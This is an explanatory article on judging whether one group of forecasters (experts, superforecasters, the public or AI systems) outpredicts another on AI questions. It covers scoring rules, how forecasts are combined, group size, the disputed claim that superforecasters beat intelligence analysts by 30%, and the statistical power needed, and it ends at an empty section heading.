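# How to test whether one group of forecasters beats another on AI

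## What it means for one group to forecast better than another

Researchers who build AI systems, economists and policy specialists who study their effects, forecasters with good records on other subjects, and members of the public all make forecasts about AI progress, and these groups often disagree. Since the early 2020s, several research teams have put identical questions about AI to more than one group and scored the forecasts once the outcomes were known, hoping to learn whose to trust. The scores are easy to calculate but harder to interpret, because they can be enough to answer one question but not another that sounds similar.

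### The groups and their claims

In this literature, a domain expert is someone the organisers recruit for knowledge of the subject, and each study sets its own criteria. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes LEAP, a repeated survey that the Forecasting Research Institute has run since 2025. The organisers gathered 339 experts: much-cited AI scientists, technical staff at leading AI companies, prominent economists and influential policy specialists. They selected for standing, looking for people whom policymakers would be inclined to consult, and did not require a record of accurate forecasts.

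Organisers, by contrast, pick superforecasters for their top accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on short-horizon geopolitical questions, regardless of their subject knowledge. Most of the superforecasters on LEAP finished in the top 2% in at least one year of a tournament that the US intelligence community sponsored in the 2010s. The rest earned the title on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site.

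*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, a 2017 survey of AI researchers, treats it as an open question whether the researchers' forecasts should be believed. It points out that experts in politics had forecast worse than crude statistical extrapolation, and that AI should be even harder to forecast because it depends on scientific breakthroughs. On the other hand, long-run progress in fields such as computer hardware and solar energy has been strikingly regular, as have some trends in AI performance, and experts could use that regularity to make forecasts. But a diligent outsider could look up the same trends. A better argument for the researchers is that some AI forecasts require an understanding of what causes those trends.

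Superforecasters have a good track record, though on other subjects. There is reason to expect economists and policy specialists to forecast well because many questions labeled "AI" are about something else, such as the share of US electricity that goes to AI or sales of newly approved drugs. Machine-learning researchers may also lack expertise on those questions. There is the least reason to expect accurate forecasts from individual members of the public. The public's forecasts are useful mainly for checking whether either elite group improves on them.

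### One question, from wording to score

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which put questions about AI and other dangers to experts and superforecasters. One question asked in which year an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the annual contest for school students. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that outcome a probability of 2.3% and domain experts 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

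A question resolves when someone judges its outcome by criteria that the organisers fixed in advance. The usual score is then the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability *p* and the outcome *o* (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over all *N* questions:

Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ (*p* − *o*)²

Lower is better. For the olympiad question the superforecasters' figure earns (0.023 − 1)² = 0.955 and the experts' (0.086 − 1)² = 0.835. Both are dreadful, since a person who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. (Brier's original version adds up the squared errors for "yes" and "no", so its numbers come out twice as large.)

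The experts did better here by 0.119. If no AI had won gold, the superforecasters would have done better, but only by 0.007. Over many questions with these two forecasts, the experts would do better overall if the events happened more than about 5.5% of the time, the midpoint between the two probabilities. A single outcome cannot show whether the true rate is above or below that.

A question's resolution criteria can matter as much as the forecast. In 2025 LEAP asked for the probability that AI would solve, or substantially assist in solving, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027, 2030 and 2040. These are seven famous mathematics problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers prizes. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that the median expert gave 10% for 2027. The superforecaster Dan Mayland gave 2%. He explained in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks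 Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* that "solved" meant recognized as solved by the Clay institute, which waits at least two years after publication, so a solution would have had to appear by the end of 2025.

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published an AI-made solution to one of the seven prize problems, the Navier-Stokes problem about the flow of fluids, as Smithsonian Magazine reported in *AI May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*. Under the two-year rule, the Clay institute cannot accept it before September 2028. On Mayland's reading, the 2027 question will therefore resolve "no", and his 2% will score 0.0004 against 0.01 for the expert median. A question about the proof itself would have resolved "yes", and the same forecasts would have scored 0.96 and 0.81, putting the experts ahead, though Mayland would surely have answered that question differently.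 Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who also sits on the panel, had put the chance at 7% by December 2027. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) called that figure "woefully off". It was woefully off as a forecast of AI, but it looks rather good as a forecast of how the question will resolve.

### What a comparison can be asked to show

Suppose a study's superforecasters get a lower average Brier score than its experts. This means that the people recruited as superforecasters did better on those questions than the people recruited as experts. Whether expertise helps is a causal question about whether the same experts would have forecast worse without their knowledge, though readers often take the difference in scores as evidence that it does not help. A decision maker needs to know which group's combined forecast to use, since nobody has to rely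 on one randomly chosen member of a group.

The answers can differ even in a very small example. Suppose there are two questions, one about language models and one about robots, and both events happen. Two AI researchers forecast both questions. One knows about language models and the other knows about robots. Each says 90% when they know the subject and 30% when they don't. Two generalists say 55% to both questions.

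| Forecast | Language-model question | Robot question | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model researcher | 90% | 30% | 0.25 |
| Robotics researcher | 30% | 90% | 0.25 |
| Each generalist | 55% | 55% | 0.20 |
| Average of the two researchers | 60% | 60% | 0.16 |
| Average of the two generalists | 55% | 55% | 0.20 |

Compared individually, the generalists forecast more accurately than the researchers. Yet expertise does improve accuracy here, because it cuts a researcher's error on the familiar question from 0.49 to 0.01. The decision maker should use the researchers' average forecast, which is more accurate than the generalists' average because the two researchers err on different questions.

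Something similar happened in a much-cited study by Goldstein and colleagues, which compared forecasters from the Good Judgment Project, a university team, with US intelligence analysts who had access to classified information. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022), a review of the evidence, reports that the plain average of the forecasters' predictions did notably worse than the analysts. The project's best aggregate forecast did better than the analysts. Among other things, it gave more weight to people with good records and then pushed the result towards 0 or 1. The analysts' forecasts were combined differently, through an internal prediction market. When the forecasters also used a market, the two groups performed about equally.

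The pool held thousands of ordinary forecasters and a few dozen superforecasters, and no one had scored the superforecasters alone. Later accounts still turned the result into the claim that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts by 30%. It is also unclear how expert the analysts were on the questions they answered. One commenter on the review gave the hypothetical example of a specialist in Horn of Africa politics forecasting the price of the ruble.

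A decision maker can now get forecasts from AI systems as well as from groups of people. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* puts the best AI systems about level with superforecasters on that benchmark, which scores forecasts from both AI systems and people.

### Nobody assigns the labels at random

The Good Judgment Project could make some causal claims because it randomly assigned its forecasters to different conditions. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) reports that training against common biases improved accuracy by about 10%, and that teamwork or prediction markets added roughly another 10% over working alone. Experimenters can't randomly assign people ten years of experience in machine learning. AI researchers differ from superforecasters in what they know, but probably also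 in how used they are to stating probabilities and how much spare time they have for a survey. Some may have entered the field because they already expected AI to go far. A gap in scores between the two groups combines the effects of all these differences.

Organisers also select superforecasters for forecasting skill, which is what the comparison measures, but select experts for something else. Superforecasters would therefore start with an advantage even if knowledge and forecasting talent mattered equally. A more even match would compare them with the AI researchers who have the best forecasting records. Something similar is suggested by technicalities and colleagues, who propose looking for competent machine-learning professionals who are keen on forecasting, though they have only 40% confidence in the idea.

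The top 2% of forecasters in any contest will include some lucky people, whose scores should fall the next year. Tetlock and colleagues found no such fall among their superforecasters, which is good evidence of skill. But in the meantime the project had put the superforecasters into elite teams of twelve and told them they were super, which accounts for some of their continued success. Tetlock and colleagues wanted further experiments on how well these people would have done without the label. All of this evidence comes from geopolitics, so it leaves open how far the superforecasters' advantage carries over to other subjects.

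### Simple baselines

One group may beat another only because the other group forecast badly. Comparisons therefore need a simple baseline, which is a forecast that takes no judgement to produce. The most common baselines are "no change", which repeats the latest value or, for an event, predicts that the event will not happen, and "the trend continues", which extends the recent rate of growth.

These baselines are harder to beat than they sound. The Forecasting Research Institute found that, across the 38 XPT questions that had resolved by 2025, individual forecasters in both groups easily outscored the public but failed to beat either baseline. Many of those questions concerned unlikely events that did not occur, or quantities that change slowly. AI benchmarks can change much faster. According to Todd, AI systems' score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, rose from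 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026, so a "no change" forecast would have missed by 54 percentage points.

The trend baseline depends on the choice of scale, because a straight line through percentage scores and a straight line through their logarithms soon diverge. Going from 2% to 4% is a gain of two points on the first scale and a doubling on the second. Researchers who choose the scale after seeing the results can make the baseline stronger or weaker to suit themselves.

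### From political experts to AI

The psychologist Philip Tetlock began testing experts in the 1980s. Eminent analysts of the cold war disagreed about how it was going and what would follow, which made Tetlock wonder what "expert" meant, as Harford (2026) recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* Over almost 20 years, 284 experts made about 29,000 predictions, typically by rating three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election. The experts were overconfident, and simple rules that extended the recent past outperformed them. In *Fireside chat with Philip Tetlock*, he recalls the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's quip that the average expert in the study would struggle to outperform an attentive reader of the New York Times, and calls it more or less accurate.

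This work, which Tetlock published as a book in 2005, is weaker evidence that experts forecast badly than people often claim. The experts were anonymous and had no prize to win, and Tetlock and colleagues later wrote that the design did not encourage anyone's best performance. It also did not compare experts with skilled forecasters, because no one had yet identified any.

That changed with the tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran from 2011 to 2015. Five teams and a control group gave probabilities on hundreds of questions, mostly about events between a month and a year away. The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock ran with Barbara Mellers, won the tournament and created the superforecasters in the process. IARPA chose questions for which a reasonable probability lay between 10% and 90%, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices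 from the Good Judgment Project*. Superforecasters thus earned their name on questions rather unlike the olympiad one, to which they gave a probability of 2.3%.

AI questions came later. The 2017 survey asked researchers to predict when a list of milestones would be reached. They expected many of them within ten years, and the survey paper noted that these would in time show how reliable individual experts were. Contests on AI benchmark scores began in 2021, the XPT followed in 2022 and LEAP in 2025. The record is still thin, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, lists the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

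### How a comparison can mislead

- The choice of scoring rule, or of the method for combining a group's forecasts, can change which group wins.
- With a few dozen resolved questions, many of which turn on the same burst of AI progress, luck can look like skill.
- When the groups read each other's arguments before giving their final answers, persuasion can erase a difference that was there at the start.
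- A group with a directional lean, expecting faster progress on every question, will win when AI moves fast and lose when it moves slowly, even if it is no better at telling which things will happen.
- The people who agree to take part may be unusual for their group, and one group may work much harder than the other.
- Forecasts can shift with the wording of a question or the format of the answer, so a gap between groups may partly reflect how the organisers asked.
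- Whoever selects the questions can favour one group without meaning to, and the questions that resolve first may not resemble the rest.
- Accuracy over one or two years may say little about accuracy over twenty.

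## How scoring and combining forecasts can change the winner

Organisers can use the Brier score or another scoring rule. They can score each person separately, or combine a group's answers into one aggregate forecast and score that. Either choice can change which group wins, even though nobody's forecast has changed.

### What the Brier and log scores reward

Let *q* be the probability that a forecaster gave to what actually happened. If the forecaster said 30% and the event did not happen, *q* is 0.7. For a yes/no question,

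Brier score = (1 − *q*)²

Log score = −ln *q*

Organisers also average the log score over questions, and lower is better. (Some writers drop the minus sign, which makes higher better.) Both are proper scoring rules, meaning forecasters expect their best score when they report what they believe.

The two scores differ most on confident mistakes. A Brier score can't be worse than 1, but a log score has no upper limit. Someone who gave 10% to what happened gets a log score of 2.3, someone who gave 1% gets 4.6, and someone who gave 0% gets infinity. On the XPT's olympiad question, the experts' Brier score was 12% lower than the superforecasters', and their log score was 35% lower.

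The log score also penalizes overconfidence more than caution. Suppose an event has a true chance of 90%, and one forecaster says 95% while another says 85%. On average, each does 0.0025 worse in Brier score than someone who says 90%, but in log score the 95% forecaster loses about twice as much as the 85% forecaster. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) proves that when two forecasts miss the true probability by the same amount, the one nearer 50% gets the better expected log score.

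### A reversal over ten questions

Suppose two groups forecast the same ten questions. Group S gives the actual outcome a 95% probability on nine questions and 1% on the other. Group E gives the actual outcome 68% on all ten.

| | Group S | Group E | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average Brier score | 0.100 | 0.102 | S |
| Average log score | 0.51 | 0.39 | E |

Nearly all of S's loss comes from one question. If S had said 0% there, it would still have won narrowly on the Brier score, but its log score would have been infinite. If S had said 4%, it would have won on both. The winner on the log score therefore depends on the difference between 1% and 4% on a single question, and few forecasters could defend such a fine distinction.

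E is the right winner when one confident mistake can be ruinous. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) explains that log scores add up across independent events. A group's total therefore depends only on the probability it gave to the whole run of outcomes. E gave this run a probability of 2.1% (0.68 to the tenth power), and S gave it 0.6%. Suppose two gamblers face the same odds and split all their money between "yes" and "no" each time, one in proportion to S's probabilities and the other in proportion to E's. The gambler who followed S would end up with less than a third of the other's money.

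Most people who use forecasts want to know whether a probability is high enough to act on. Suppose all ten events happened, and a government wanted to prepare for them. If it prepares whenever the probability is above 50%, it misses one event by following S and none by following E. If preparing is expensive and it waits for 80%, it still misses one by following S but misses all ten by following E.

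Merkle and Steyvers explain in *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule* that any proper score for yes/no questions amounts to a weighted sum of the losses at every possible threshold for acting. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, which makes sense when the forecasts have many users with different needs. The log score puts about 25 times as much weight on a threshold of 1% as on one of 50%, so it suits forecasts of catastrophes, where people might act on a very small probability. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) similarly recommends fitting the score to the task, and suggests the Brier score where overconfidence is less dangerous.

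Reversals happen with real forecasts too. Merkle and Steyvers ranked ten people who had answered the same 21 questions on a public forecasting site, once by Brier score and once by log score. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.15, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The person who came third on the Brier score came last on the log score, because some of their extreme forecasts were wrong. Ten people is a small sample, though, and most earlier researchers had found that the popular scores rank people in much the same order. A reversal is most likely when the contest is close and one side has made a few extreme mistakes, and forecasts of AI have included several such mistakes.

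Organisers can also change the winner by comparing median scores instead of means. In the example, S's median Brier score over the ten questions is 0.0025, against 0.102 for E, because S's one very bad forecast doesn't affect the median. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) reports that expert forecasters did much better than OpenAI's o3 model, with a Brier score of 0.0225 against 0.1352. But 0.0225 is the experts' median score, and their mean over the same 157 questions was 0.1573. If o3's score is a mean, as Brier scores usually are, o3 beat the experts when both are compared by mean.

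### Scores for numerical forecasts

Many questions about AI ask for a number, such as a benchmark score or an amount of spending. Forecasters then usually give quantiles. A 90th percentile, for example, is a value that they think the outcome has a 90% chance of not exceeding. For a quantile at level *τ*, with forecast *x* and outcome *y*,

Quantile score = *τ* × (*y* − *x*) if the outcome is at or above the forecast

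Quantile score = (1 − *τ*) × (*x* − *y*) if the outcome is below it

Suppose a forecaster's 90th percentile for a benchmark score is 80%. If AI systems reach 94%, the forecaster's quantile score is 0.9 × 14 = 12.6. If they reach only 66%, it is 0.1 × 14 = 1.4. Outcomes should rarely exceed the 90th percentile, so the penalty per point is nine times as large for outcomes above it as for outcomes below it. With that ratio, forecasters do best on average by reporting their true 90th percentile.

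The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, covers the whole range of a forecast at once. If *F*(*z*) is the forecaster's probability that the outcome will be at most *z*,

CRPS = ∫ (*F*(*z*) − *o*(*z*))² d*z*

where *o*(*z*) is 1 if the outcome was at most *z* and 0 otherwise. This is the Brier score for the question "Will it be at most *z*?", added up over every possible *z*. Forecasters get credit for putting probability near the outcome even if they don't hit it exactly. Someone who names one number with complete certainty gets their plain error as a score.

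Both scores are in the units of the question, so the choice of units can change which group wins. Suppose the outcome is 100, and one group forecast 20 while the other forecast 200. On a linear scale, the first group was closer because it missed by 80 rather than 100. On a logarithmic scale, the second group was closer because it was off by a factor of two rather than five. The logarithmic scale is usually more sensible for quantities that grow exponentially, as many in AI do, but organisers need to choose the scale in advance.

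The CRPS is also insensitive to location bias, a habit of placing forecasts too high or too low, according to *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data* (2024). It penalizes ten misses on the same side no more heavily than five on each side, though the first pattern is much better evidence of a problem with the forecaster's view.

### Standardised scores

On sites where people choose their own questions, they can get a good Brier score by picking easy ones. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) deals with this by standardising the scores within each question:

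Standardised score = (forecaster's score − average score on that question) / standard deviation of scores on that question

Standardising a score means subtracting the average score on that question, which adjusts for difficulty, and dividing by the standard deviation, which changes how much each question counts. Suppose Ann and Bob answer two questions. Ann gives 1% and Bob 3% to an event that doesn't happen. Ann then gives 20% and Bob 80% to an event that does. Bob wins on average Brier scores, where lower is better, by 0.02 to 0.32. On standardised scores they tie, because each has won one question and standardising removes the size of the win.

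The division does more harm when events are improbable. On the XPT's olympiad question, the experts had far more to gain in Brier score over the superforecasters if the event happened than to lose if it didn't, so they could come out ahead over many such questions even if the events were rare. Standardising between the two groups makes the gain and the loss equal, so the experts would win only if the events happened more than half the time. The superforecasters' forecast of 2.3% would win even if the true rate were 40%.

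Much the same happens in a large pool, because scores on an improbable question vary far less when the event doesn't happen. A standardised Brier score is therefore no longer proper. Someone who believes 8%, in a crowd whose forecasts cluster around 8%, would get the best expected score by reporting less than 1%. If both groups have answered the same questions, organisers can avoid the problem by comparing average raw scores.

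### Ways of combining a group's forecasts

Suppose five people give an event probabilities of 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 60%. The table shows five ways to combine these into one forecast, with the Brier score each would get.

| Method | Combined forecast | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 19.4% | 0.65 | 0.038 |
| Mean, with half the weight on the person who said 5% | 14.0% | 0.74 | 0.020 |
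| Geometric mean of odds | 11.9% | 0.78 | 0.014 |
| Median | 10.0% | 0.81 | 0.010 |
| Geometric mean of odds, extremised | 4.7% | 0.91 | 0.002 |

A single outlier, here the 60%, can move the mean a lot. The median doesn't depend on how far out the outliers are. The geometric mean of odds is the *n*th root of the product of the *n* forecasts' odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), converted back to a probability. Very confident forecasts strongly affect it, and a single 0% makes the group forecast 0%. The second row weights forecasters by past performance, assuming that the person who said 5% has the best record.

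Extremising pushes a combined forecast towards 0% or 100%, in this case by raising the odds to the power 1.5. It helps when forecasters have different evidence. If five people each know a different reason to doubt an event and each says 10%, someone who knew all five reasons would go lower. But if all five have read the same news story, 10% may already be right, and extremising would make the forecast too low.

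No method of combining forecasts is best for every group. A group whose main fault is random noise needs a different method from one whose members are all overcautious. In the forecasting tournaments covered by *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026), the median generally beat the mean. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, combined repeated forecasts from an AI system and found the plain mean hard to beat. They also gained a lot from extremising (moving forecasts further from 50%), because language models tend to hedge towards the middle. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2022) compared many methods on geopolitical forecasts by how much each reduces bias, reduces random noise or adds information.

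Using the same method to combine each group's forecasts is fairer than using different ones, but it can still favor one group. According to Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, of the forecasting company Good Judgment, aggregation algorithms generally add little to the accuracy of superforecasters. An algorithm that greatly improves the experts' combined forecast might therefore barely change the superforecasters'. That improvement would be a good reason to use the algorithm on the experts' forecasts, but it would be weak evidence that the experts are better forecasters.

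### Why group size matters

Averaging cancels the errors that differ from person to person and leaves the errors that everyone shares. Suppose each person's forecast differs from the best possible probability by a shared error *b* plus an independent personal error with standard deviation *s*. The mean of *n* forecasts then has an expected squared error of

*b*² + *s*²/*n*

Suppose two groups both have personal errors of 30 percentage points, but the better group has a shared error of 10 points and the worse group has one of 12. If we average eight forecasts from each group, the better group wins, with an expected squared error of 0.021 against 0.026. If we average eight forecasts from the better group and a hundred from the worse one, the worse group wins, with 0.015 against 0.021. Medians behave in much the same way. In the XPT, taking medians improved accuracy by about one standard deviation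 over individual forecasts, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, far more than any difference between the tournament's groups of experts and superforecasters.

In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope measured how quickly error falls as more forecasts are averaged. They asked 208 academic experts to forecast how hard online workers would work at a button-pressing task under 15 different incentives. A single expert missed by 169 points on average. Averaging the forecasts of five experts reduced the error to 114 points, averaging twenty reduced it to 99, and averaging all 208 reduced it to 93. Comparisons are therefore most misleading when they set a crowd against one person or a handful.

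The repair is to draw equal-sized groups again and again. To compare 200 experts with eight superforecasters, the analyst picks eight experts at random, takes their median on every question and scores it. The analyst then repeats this thousands of times with fresh draws and averages the scores. The result is what a typical panel of eight experts would achieve, which is a fair match for the eight superforecasters. (A decision maker who can consult all 200 experts should still look at the median of all 200.)

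DellaVigna and Pope used this method to check a surprising result. The experts had much smaller errors than a larger sample of online workers who made the same forecasts, but the workers' average forecast ranked the 15 incentives more accurately, with a rank correlation of 0.95 against 0.83 for the experts. To test whether the workers did better only because there were more of them, DellaVigna and Pope drew 10,000 samples of 208 workers. The average correlation was still 0.94, so the larger sample did not explain the result. The workers had consistently guessed too low, which made their errors larger but did not affect how they ranked the incentives.

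Comparisons between people and AI systems often involve groups of unequal size. *ForecastBench* (Karger et al., 2024) scored the median forecast of 500 members of the public and the median of 39 superforecasters, who supplied about eight forecasts per question. When the Forecasting Research Institute later compared AI models with the superforecasters' median, a commenter objected that this set one model against a crowd. The commenter wanted to see one model against one superforecaster, or a crowd of models against a crowd of people.

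Alur and colleagues came closer to the second of these by combining many runs of their AI system, and found it statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters on ForecastBench. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026), a study of AI forecasters, is stricter in another way, in that it compares the combined forecast of two systems with that of a third, using only questions that all three answered.

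### The claim that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts by 30%

One of the best-known claims about superforecasters depends heavily on how forecasts are combined. In November 2013, Washington Post columnist David Ignatius wrote that the top forecasters in the government's tournament had done about 30% better than the average for intelligence analysts with access to secret intercepts. Karvetski (2021) called the winners superforecasters and put their margin at over 30% in *Superforecasters*, published by Good Judgment.

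The usual source for the claim is the study by Goldstein and colleagues, which covered 139 questions between fall 2013 and early summer 2014. They used the price on the analysts' internal prediction market as that group's probability for each event. *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* (Stastny and Lehner, 2018) describes this market as having thousands of participants, several hundred of them regulars. The market's average Brier score was 0.23.

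The Good Judgment Project's best score was 0.15, or 34.7% lower. It came from an extremising algorithm called All Surveys Logit, whose weights reflected expertise and psychological test results as well as past accuracy. Set out by method, the comparison has large gaps:

| Method | Good Judgment Project | Intelligence analysts |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction market | About level with the analysts' market | 0.23 |
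| Plain average of forecasts | Notably worse than the analysts' market | No data |
| All Surveys Logit | 0.15 | No data |

The 2022 review by technicalities and colleagues implies that the 30% edge came partly from the method of combining forecasts. The project's own forecasters did much better when an algorithm combined their answers than when they traded on a market. The analysts might well have improved too, but nobody collected their individual forecasts and combined them with the algorithm.

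Technicalities and colleagues also raised two smaller problems. First, Goldstein and colleagues picked All Surveys Logit after the fact from about twenty methods, though they answered that several others came within 2% of it. Second, the project rewarded its forecasters on the average of their daily Brier scores, while the markets used a different rule. Averaging daily scores isn't a proper scoring rule when a question can close early. If an event happens soon, the average covers only a few days, so each day's forecast counts for more, which gives forecasters a reason to overstate the chance of such events.

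In the replies, Tim Oliver pointed out that the review had wrongly called the winners superforecasters, and its authors corrected the text. Oliver also asked how they knew that the method explained the gap, when the project's forecasters had received gift cards and the analysts may have trusted secret information too much. Misha Yagudin, who co-wrote the review, replied that "likely partly" was about as much as the evidence supported. That seems right, because the table shows that the method could account for the gap, but not how much of the gap it explains.

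Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, replying for Good Judgment, compared superforecasters with analysts indirectly. The year after the All Surveys Logit algorithm beat the analysts' market by 34.7%, the project ran a market for superforecasters only, and its accuracy did not differ significantly from the algorithm's. They inferred that superforecasters would probably have beaten the analysts if both groups had used markets.

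This argument is reasonable, and it fits a remark quoted by AI Impacts that superforecasters beat the project's own market by about the same 25% to 30%. But it combines results from different questions in different years, and finding no significant difference between two groups doesn't show that they are equal. Most likely, ordinary project forecasters were about as good as the analysts, and superforecasters, as the best of several thousand people, were better than both. These results don't show whether superforecasters would have beaten the best few dozen analysts.

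The analysts' market may also be an unusually strong opponent. Stastny and Lehner took 99 forecasts from written intelligence reports and asked other analysts what probabilities the reports implied. The market's probabilities were closer to the truth by 0.114 on average. Mandel (2019) objected in *Too soon to tell* that the traders were volunteers and probably more comfortable with numbers than most analysts. If so, the typical analyst might have lost to the project by more than the market did.

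The origin of the 30% figure is unclear. When Ignatius's column appeared, fewer than a fifth of the 139 questions had closed. One commenter on the review said that someone had leaked early results to Ignatius, and Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler wondered whether those results came from the previous year. Technicalities and colleagues looked for studies comparing a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts and found one, an unpublished extension of work by Sell and colleagues, in which the forecasters were ahead by about 3%.

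*Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) cites evidence that the skill of the people in a crowd may matter more to its accuracy than the method of combining their forecasts. But a comparison between two groups can only reveal a difference in skill if both groups' forecasts are combined by the same method.

### What to fix before the outcomes are known

In a close contest, organisers who choose a score or a method of combining forecasts after seeing the outcomes can usually find one that favours whichever side they prefer. So they should specify both in writing, in some detail, before they see the outcomes.

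For the log score, "in some detail" includes how to handle forecasts of 0% and 100%. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* notes that there are many ways to adjust them and little reason to prefer one, but the choice can change which group wins. Suppose group S, in the ten-question example, had forecast 0% on its bad question. If the organisers raise every 0% to 1%, E wins with a score of 0.39 against 0.51 for S. If they raise it to 5%, S wins with 0.35 against 0.39 for E.

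The plan should also name one main method of combining forecasts and apply it to both groups. The median is a sensible default because it has no settings to adjust. If organisers want to use performance weights or extremising, they should set them using earlier questions, with the same procedure and the same amount of past data for each group. They should also state how many forecasts go into each median and what happens when some people skip a question. Drawing equal-sized groups separately for each question solves most of the problems caused by skipped questions.

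Organisers can still report other measures, as long as they make clear which ones they chose in advance. DellaVigna and Pope had registered three measures of accuracy. They added rank order later, after colleagues suggested it at seminars, and said so. Readers therefore know that the experts won on a measure chosen beforehand, and that the online workers' success on rank order was found later and should be tested again.

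## How many resolved questions a comparison needs

The weaker group can win a comparison by luck, even if organisers fix the scoring rule and the method of combining forecasts in advance. Only a large number of resolved questions makes this unlikely, and comparisons on AI have rarely had that many. The XPT, for example, had 38 resolved questions by 2025.

### Why more forecasters can't make up for too few questions

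Suppose an event has a true chance of 65%, and one group's median forecast is 70% while the other's is 60%. Both miss by five points, so neither group is better. If the event happens, the first group wins with a Brier score of 0.09 against 0.16. If it doesn't, the second wins with 0.36 against 0.49. Only more questions can even out this luck, because adding a thousand people to each group would leave the medians about where they are, and one group would still win.

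Surveying more forecasters gives a more reliable picture of what a group thinks, but it still takes many resolved questions to learn which group to believe. METR (2025), in *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, reported a pilot survey of eight experts and ten superforecasters. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, asked for the chance that AI progress would become three times as fast by 2029. The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. METR warned that some of the group figures were fragile, because participants' answers to several questions differed by several orders of magnitude. Surveying eighty experts instead of eight would have given a firmer median.

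### Why both groups should answer the same questions

Besides stopping a group from gaining by picking easy questions, a shared set makes the comparison more precise. An analyst can subtract one group's score from the other's on each question and average the differences. The standard error of that average, meaning the typical size of its error from chance, is the standard deviation of the differences divided by the square root of the number of questions. The variance (the standard deviation squared) follows from

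Variance of the difference = variance of A's scores + variance of B's scores − 2 × covariance

The covariance is large when the groups do well and badly on the same questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains that, for AI benchmarks, pairing reduces the standard error as long as the two sides agree somewhat on which questions are easy. Suppose each group's Brier scores have a standard deviation of 0.25 across questions, with a correlation of 0.82 between the groups. The differences then have a standard deviation of 0.15. If the groups answered separate sets of questions, the corresponding figure would be 0.35, and each group would need about five and a half times as many questions for the same precision. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) generally recommends pairing because it adds precision without requiring more questions.

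Overlapping margins of error do not show that two groups are level, though this is a common mistake. *ForecastBench* gives a hypothetical case in which one AI model beats another by the same tiny amount on every question. The margins for their scores would overlap almost completely, but a paired test, which uses the difference in scores on each question, would show that the first model is better. *Pre-game paired-comparison modeling of professional League of Legends map outcomes* (2026), a study of forecasts for video-game matches, also states that the standard error of a single score is never the right one to use for the difference between two scores.

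Pairing discards questions that only one side answered, which can matter a good deal. In September 2024, a bot called mf-bot-3 ranked 40th on a leaderboard of AI forecasters run by Metaculus, a forecasting website, but first when the site compared each bot with professional forecasters on shared questions. One reason was that the bot had given a 1% probability to the actual outcome of a question about a music award. The professionals had not forecast that question, so the comparison excluded it. Metaculus attributed the jump in rank mostly to noise.

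### An illustrative power calculation

The power of a test is the chance that it detects a difference that really exists. By convention, researchers aim for 80% power while accepting a 5% risk of announcing a difference when there is none. For a paired comparison on unrelated questions, the number needed is roughly

*N* = ((1.96 + 0.84) × standard deviation / true gap)²

where 1.96 comes from the 5% and 0.84 from the 80%. As an illustration, let the true gap in Brier score be 0.02 and the standard deviation of the per-question differences 0.15. Then *N* = (2.8 × 7.5)², or about 441 questions.

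These numbers are invented, but they are close to what would happen if every question were a toss-up and one group always said 50% while the other always missed by 15 points, saying 35% or 65%. That is a sizeable difference in skill, but detecting it reliably still takes hundreds of questions. Halving the gap would quadruple the number of questions needed.

By the same formula, the smallest gap detectable with *N* questions at 80% power is 2.8 × 0.15 / √*N*. With 38 questions it is about 0.07. With four it is about 0.21, nearly the whole distance between a perfect forecaster and someone who says 50% to everything. Even that figure is too low, because an analyst with four questions has to estimate the standard deviation from those four. *What a Forecasting Leaderboard Can Establish* (2026) allows for this by replacing 1.96 and 0.84 with larger multipliers, which raises the detectable gap with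 four questions to about 0.31.

If the true gap in average score is 0.02, a comparison on 38 questions will find a significant difference only about 13% of the time, and the worse group will get the better average score about one time in five. An observed gap has to be about 0.05 or more to be significant, so any significant gap will be more than twice as large as the true one.

Researchers sometimes overstate their statistical power. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) compares methods for improving language models' answers on 150 shared questions and concludes that its design can identify differences of roughly five to six percentage points. The typical standard error was 2.6 points, so a difference of that size is about two standard errors and would reach significance only a little more than half the time. For 80% power, the true difference would have to be about 7.3 points.

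### When one surprise decides many questions

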